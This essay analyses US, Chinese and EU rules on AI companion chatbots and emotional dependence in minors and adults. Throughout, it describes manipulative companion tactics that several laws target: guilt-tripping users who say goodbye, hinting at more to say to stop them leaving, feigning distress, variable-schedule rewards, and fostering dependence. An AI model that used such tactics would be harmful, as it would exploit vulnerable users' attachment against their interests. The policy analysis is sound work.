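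Oregon's law contains the provision most like a theory of addiction. It prohibits giving minors rewards or affirmations, "on a variable schedule or otherwise", that serve to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. Slot machines use variable schedules, paying out unpredictably so that people keep playing. A plaintiff would have to prove the purpose of the rewards, which a company's internal documents might reveal, but would not have to meet any criteria for addiction. The law also bars chatbots from simulating emotional dependence on the child.

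Oregon and Washington both prohibit companion chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, a tactic De Freitas and colleagues studied. But Oregon's rule does not clearly cover a more effective tactic, hinting that the companion has one more thing to say. Washington's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it, though a company could argue that a hint does not discourage a break. A simpler rule would require the chatbot to let the user leave after one goodbye.

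### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress has considered a much blunter rule. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from his office. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. The ban would apply whether or not a companion had harmed the minor using it, so a prosecutor would not need any evidence about a teenager's mental health.

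In August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the Senate and House disagree over whether platforms should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. In Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), the digital rights group EFF objects to the parental controls in another federal bill.

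The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission acted under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The state laws mostly lack companies' own evidence about which features harm users, and the answers could still provide it.

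Congress could also override the state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do this for state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also proposed federal legislation that would leave state child-safety laws in place. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had passed no law overriding the companion-chatbot laws by early December 2026. If Congress passed one with the child-safety exception, state rules for minors would survive, but rules that protect adults, such as article 47, would be more vulnerable to being overridden.

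### Moral panic and vague rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sees much of this legislation as a familiar overreaction. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators react reflexively to every new technology by trying to protect children from it. Ambrose thinks many chatbot bills copy measures that failed for social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Nearly 100 state bills had been introduced by August 2026, so companies may also face differing state rules that are costly to follow and protect few children. ITIF prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards against documented harms.

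The criticism is strongest against the GUARD Act and the broadest parts of S9051B. Many teenagers use companions without apparent harm, and nobody has shown that an occasional compliment or a remembered birthday injures them. But past moral panics do not prove that this concern is mistaken. Some state rules also fit ITIF's own description of a targeted safeguard, such as those that ban chatbots from feigning distress when a user says goodbye, a behavior researchers have documented in popular apps.

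Parents will only use parental controls if they know that an app is risky, and Sewell Setzer's mother says she did not know. SB 1119 tries to address this by making protective settings the default when no parent has linked an account.

*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, another think tank, calls for objective requirements that companies can test against concrete product features. This is a good standard, and some rules already meet it. A tester can check whether a break reminder appears after three hours, but cannot easily check whether praise is "excessive". Regulators could publish examples of permitted and prohibited replies, though these would never cover every conversation.

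### The First Amendment

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a law that prohibits some of them because of their content must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. At an early stage of *Garcia*, the judge declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, so the question remains open.

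The most worrying precedent for the states is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had relied on studies that linked the games to aggression. The court found that the studies showed at most a correlation, and that the state needed evidence of a direct causal link to harm. Most studies of companion chatbot use also show only a correlation.

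Some provisions would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than others. Courts usually allow governments to require short factual statements from businesses, so a notice that a chatbot is not human is fairly safe. Limits on push notifications or session length restrict how a product operates more than what it says, although a company could still argue that they limit speech. Bans on opinions, flattery and expressions of emotion are the most vulnerable. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that cannot tell may make its chatbot refuse harmless conversations, and courts are suspicious of vague laws about speech because they can have this kind of effect.

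States can reply that they are protecting children from a commercial design rather than suppressing an idea. This reply is convincing when a chatbot obstructs a child who wants to leave, because the state can object to the obstruction whatever words the chatbot uses. It is less convincing when New York forbids a chatbot from giving a 17-year-old an opinion about a novel.

### What adults are left with

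Much of the worst reported harm has happened to adults. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died, and Ms. A was 26 when she was first hospitalized. In California, Washington and Oregon, adults get disclosures and crisis protocols but no protection from chatbots that manipulate users who try to end a conversation. A girl could lose this protection on her eighteenth birthday even if her attachment to the chatbot hadn't changed.

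States have good reasons to treat adults differently. Adults can choose relationships that others consider foolish, and courts are more suspicious of laws that restrict what adults may hear. But a state could extend the rule on goodbyes to adults while still allowing romance, memory and even flattery.

Age-based laws also affect adults, because companies have to find out who is a child. California lets an operator avoid checking ages by applying most of the protections for children to everyone. In New York, an adult who never proves their age should get the restricted version. User B could therefore decline the age check and get a companion that does not plead, while User A, who is happily attached, would have to prove their age to keep the companion as it was. The laws create this choice by accident, and it exists only if operators offer unverified users a restricted companion rather than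 none.

### What a recognised diagnosis would change

A diagnosis would help states show that the harm is real, but this would be of limited help in defending laws for minors against constitutional challenges, because the Supreme Court already accepts that states have a compelling interest in protecting children's psychological well-being. States have more difficulty showing that chatbots cause the harm, which a diagnosis does not establish. Experiments that varied chatbot features such as flattery or memory would help more. A diagnosis could do more for laws that protect adults, because without one a state would find it harder to justify interfering in their relationships.

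A diagnosis could also help the companies. If clinicians found that one user in 500 had the disorder, a company could argue that a ban affecting the other 499 was not narrowly tailored. The state would have to answer that nobody can identify the user with the disorder in advance, or that the prohibited practice is wrong whoever the user is.

A legislature could limit its law to people who are ill. That would spare A, but a company would have to know which users had the diagnosis before it could comply. It could ask users for medical records, or search their conversations for symptoms, which would produce many mistakes. California is moving in the opposite direction, since SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop most chatbots from trying to diagnose a child.

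The most useful change to the statutes would be a clinical definition of the harm. SB 1119 already defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", and Washington could define inappropriate emotional dependence the same way if such standards existed for it. Companies would then know more clearly what their chatbots must not encourage. But the law should still prohibit the encouragement itself, so that the state can act before a child meets the definition.

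## How Chinese and European rules define emotional dependence

China's new rule against inducing dependence protects adults as well as minors, while Washington's rule on "inappropriate emotional dependence" covers only minors. The European Commission has also proposed a rule for minors. Regulators enforcing these rules have to decide when an attachment becomes a dependence, a question psychiatrists have not settled.

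### China's ban on inducing dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The Measures might therefore cover a general chatbot like Sofia's Stevie, which New York's article 47 might not cover.

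One clause of Article 8 prohibits excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The clause is most naturally read as describing one sequence, in which the service panders to a user, who becomes dependent and then loses touch with other people. On that reading, a regulator has to prove all three steps, but a stricter regulator might treat each as a separate breach.

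Damage to relationships is close to functional impairment but covers only one part of life. User B, who dropped several friends over a companion, would meet this part of the test. A student who chatted all night and failed her exams would not meet it if she kept her friends. User A, who is devoted to a companion and still sees friends at weekends, would not meet it either.

None of the 32 articles in the Measures defines dependence, addiction or excessive pandering (City-Yuwa, *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026, complete Japanese translation). *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University, describes emotional dependence as a pathological or dysfunctional attachment in which people keep spending time with a companion although they know it harms their mental health, and find it hard to stop. This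 is nearly a definition of addiction, and much narrower than feeling a need for the chatbot. But the Measures do not require regulators to use it, so an official could treat ordinary fondness as dependence.

Some of the other articles require less proof. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into dependence. An internal plan stating such a goal could be enough evidence, even if no user had suffered. *The Main Line of AI Human-Like Interaction Regulation and Compliance Boundaries*, by the Chinese lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes inducement through human-like design as the main risk that the Measures address.

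Article 18 requires a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction to remind the user, for instance with a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. The provider must also remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Neither reminder would help B much, since B has always known that the companion is software and chats for 40 minutes a day.

Article 19 is more useful, and it also protects adults. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This would prohibit a companion from even hinting that it has one more thing to say, a tactic Oregon's law does not clearly cover.

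The strictest rule for minors, in Article 14, bars providers from offering them a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship. The rule does not mention dependence. Under the same article, children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. The Measures make no exception for existing companions, so a 16-year-old with a virtual boyfriend was due to lose him on 15 July. Article 20 requires providers to announce the end of a service in advance where possible, but not to withdraw it gradually. It also does not mention updates that change a companion's personality, like the one that caused Sofia to lose Stevie.

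### What changed from the draft

The regulator had published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text narrowed the scope by requiring the emotional interaction to be ongoing and by listing exempt services. A comparison with the draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures (Draft for Comment)* (2025), shows several other changes:

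| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing users | Providers assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | No express duty to assess dependence |
| Damage to relationships | Prohibited in itself | Prohibited together with pandering and induced dependence |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
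| After two hours | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Companions for older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |

The most important change is to how companies must assess users. The draft would have required a company to judge how dependent each user was and to intervene if it found addiction. To do so, the company would have had to search intimate conversations for a condition that nobody had defined.

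The final text reduces this surveillance but does not end it. Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, so they need some way to detect it. Article 18 applies only once a provider has noticed it, which gives companies a reason not to look closely. A company might only count hours of use, which would flag A but miss B.

The draft also told providers to restrict or end service to a user who posed a major safety risk, and to report this to the authorities. The final version instead concerns major safety risks in the service itself. Providers must assess their services for safety before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The list of required topics includes how long people use the service and how the provider handles emergencies, but does not mention dependence.

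Fines under the Measures are small for a large company. According to Latham & Watkins, they reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and had harmful consequences. The power to order a provider to stop the service is a much greater threat, but users would then lose their companions along with any harmful features.

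### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Its main requirements appear in Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, and in Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*:

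- **Relationships:** providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory:** by default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where this is necessary for safety.
- **Risk assessment:** providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
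- **Access:** parental tools must enable and control access for children under 13.

According to Recital 32, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, the limit on memory exists because a chatbot with a lasting memory can accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns of interaction. For example, a child who complains about the same friend every night may get replies that build on all the earlier complaints.

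The duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, as Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). As in New York, adults who do not prove their age could get the restricted version. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce the chatbot rules.

The Commission publicly described a broader restriction than the one in Article 14. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Article 14 restricts simulated relationships only if they are likely to create dependence. Roeingh concludes that it targets designs that turn companionship into dependence, not companionship itself.

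Parental control may be a weak safeguard for the youngest children. Galissaire describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but judging by parents' answers, only 26% did. In this age group, 16% regularly used AI companions. Of all the companion users surveyed, 59% spent more time on companions than they wanted to, but Galissaire warns against treating this as evidence of addiction.

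The KIDS Act was still a proposal when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) appeared on 7 December 2026. The Act will bind companies only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, and they can change Article 14 before then.

### Why existing EU law seemed insufficient

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç found that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though general laws might apply. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but it mainly addresses services that spread content among users, and a conversation on a companion app may involve only one user and a chatbot. The AI Act mainly requires such an app to disclose that it is AI.

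Article 5 of the AI Act goes further, banning AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. But both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

This condition protects ordinary persuasion, such as an app that talks someone into a walk. It also makes Article 5 hard to use against AI companions, because a regulator has to link a technique to a change in behaviour and then to significant harm. A single "I missed you" would hardly be enough. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a regulator could rely on months of messages, but would still have to show that together they were likely to cause significant harm.

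The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation foresaw the problem while Parliament was revising the Act. In *European Parliament’s revisions of AI Act risk jeopardising child safety*, it called the threshold for harm "so high as to be meaningless". That was too pessimistic, since likely harm is enough and the final law names age as a vulnerability. But BEUC calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble", and *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the Act fits poorly with harms that develop within a relationship. Someone may be well when they download a companion and become vulnerable only after months of using it.

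As a consumer law, the planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap for adults. The Commission had not proposed it when Galissaire wrote on 24 September 2026. Telos' *Protecting children’s minds*, a commentary on the plan, expected a proposal in the last quarter of that year.

### A companion that says it missed a child

Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. Suppose the child is 12, her parents have agreed to the app, and she talks to the companion every evening. She still plays football and sees her cousins.

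| Rule | What a regulator would have to show | Does the companion break it? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 8 (dependence) | Pandering, induced dependence and damaged relationships | Probably not while her relationships are intact |
| China, Article 14 | A virtual partner, relative or similar intimate relationship | Yes if it plays her sister; unclear if it plays a friend |
| EU proposal, Article 14 (relationships) | A design likely to create emotional dependence | Quite possibly, if such messages are a regular pattern |
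| EU proposal, Article 14 (memory) | Use of an earlier conversation without a safety reason | Yes, by default |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation, with likely significant harm | Probably not on these facts |

The Chinese clause on dependence concerns both what the provider did and what happened to the user. The word "induce" suggests that the service caused the dependence, so a regulator would need to examine the user's life as well as the app. The European test concerns the design and its probable effects, so a regulator could act before a user had lost any relationships, or before any child had used the product.

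Another clause of China's Article 8 more broadly prohibits content that may affect minors' physical or mental health, for example by encouraging bad habits. A regulator could apply this to the girl's companion without proving that it damaged her friendships, although "may affect" is even vaguer than "likely to create".

The European test could prohibit a companion that a user needs emotionally even if it does her no harm, while the Chinese test could permit one until she has stopped seeing her relatives. The Chinese test might also never apply to a child who had no friends to lose.

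The European limit on memory is the easiest rule to apply, because a tester can mention a bad day on Monday and see whether the companion brings it up on Tuesday. The rule would also take away a comfort from the girl, who would have to explain her loneliness again every evening. In China the companion could remember it, though she could delete the record.

The safety exception matters if she mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, because a chatbot that forgot them could miss the meaning of an ambiguous remark on Tuesday. Loneliness is a harder case. One lonely evening is ordinary, but a month of them might be a warning sign, and a provider can recognise that pattern only by keeping some record. It would be reasonable to let the system use the record to offer her help, but not to tell her that it missed her.

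### Testing for a boundary nobody has defined

Roeingh mainly objects that Article 14 requires providers to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependence, although the boundary is "anything but clear". The harm may appear only after months, and the same companion may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Existing questionnaires would not solve this, since none of the main dependence scales has a clinically tested cut-off.

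The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose that after six months, 4% of teenagers who use a warm companion cannot cut down, compared with 2% of those who use a plainer one. The warm design has doubled the risk, but dependence is still unlikely for any particular teenager. A regulator trying to prevent harm across millions of users would call the design "likely to create" dependence, while a company would reply that 96% of its users are fine. The final law should make clear whether "likely" refers to the increase in risk or to the chance that a particular user becomes dependent.

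Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by combining a general definition with examples. Dong and Wang (2026) think the core concepts in China's Measures need better definitions, and they recommend this approach in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services and Its Realisation*. Roeingh names three behaviours that could serve as examples in Europe: a companion acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. Testers can look for all three without deciding whether any child is dependent. But such a list would miss a companion that fosters dependence just by being kind and always available.

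Technical standards could add detail. SESEC, a European project that monitors standard-setting in China, expected national standards to come after the Chinese draft, because a high-level document could hardly set numerical thresholds for human-like AI. Standards would work well for reminders and exit buttons. A numerical threshold for dependence would be premature, and companies might design their products to score just below it.

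Another answer is to put the burden of proof on companies. An expert report for the Commission recommended that providers be required to show that their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). This would encourage research, since a company could no longer benefit from the lack of evidence. But companies still wouldn't know what to measure, and a cautious one might remove every trace of warmth. The Future of Life Institute wants protections that are clearly defined and independently verified, and the verification depends on the definition.

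Companies can compare different versions of a companion with teenagers whose families consent, even before anyone agrees on exactly where emotional dependence begins. Kirk and colleagues found early signs of dependency in adults within four weeks, so some problems may show up before release. Finding problems that develop more slowly would require monitoring after release.

Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that foster dependence. This gap seems less serious because the article covers the system's behaviour. A provider whose model keeps pleading with children would have to stop it from doing so, by retraining it if necessary.

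The exemption for small companies is a bigger weakness. A firm with a dozen employees can run a companion app for a million teenagers, and a short test before release will not detect dependence that takes six months to develop. Basing the monitoring duty on the number of users, as China does for its safety assessments, would make more sense.
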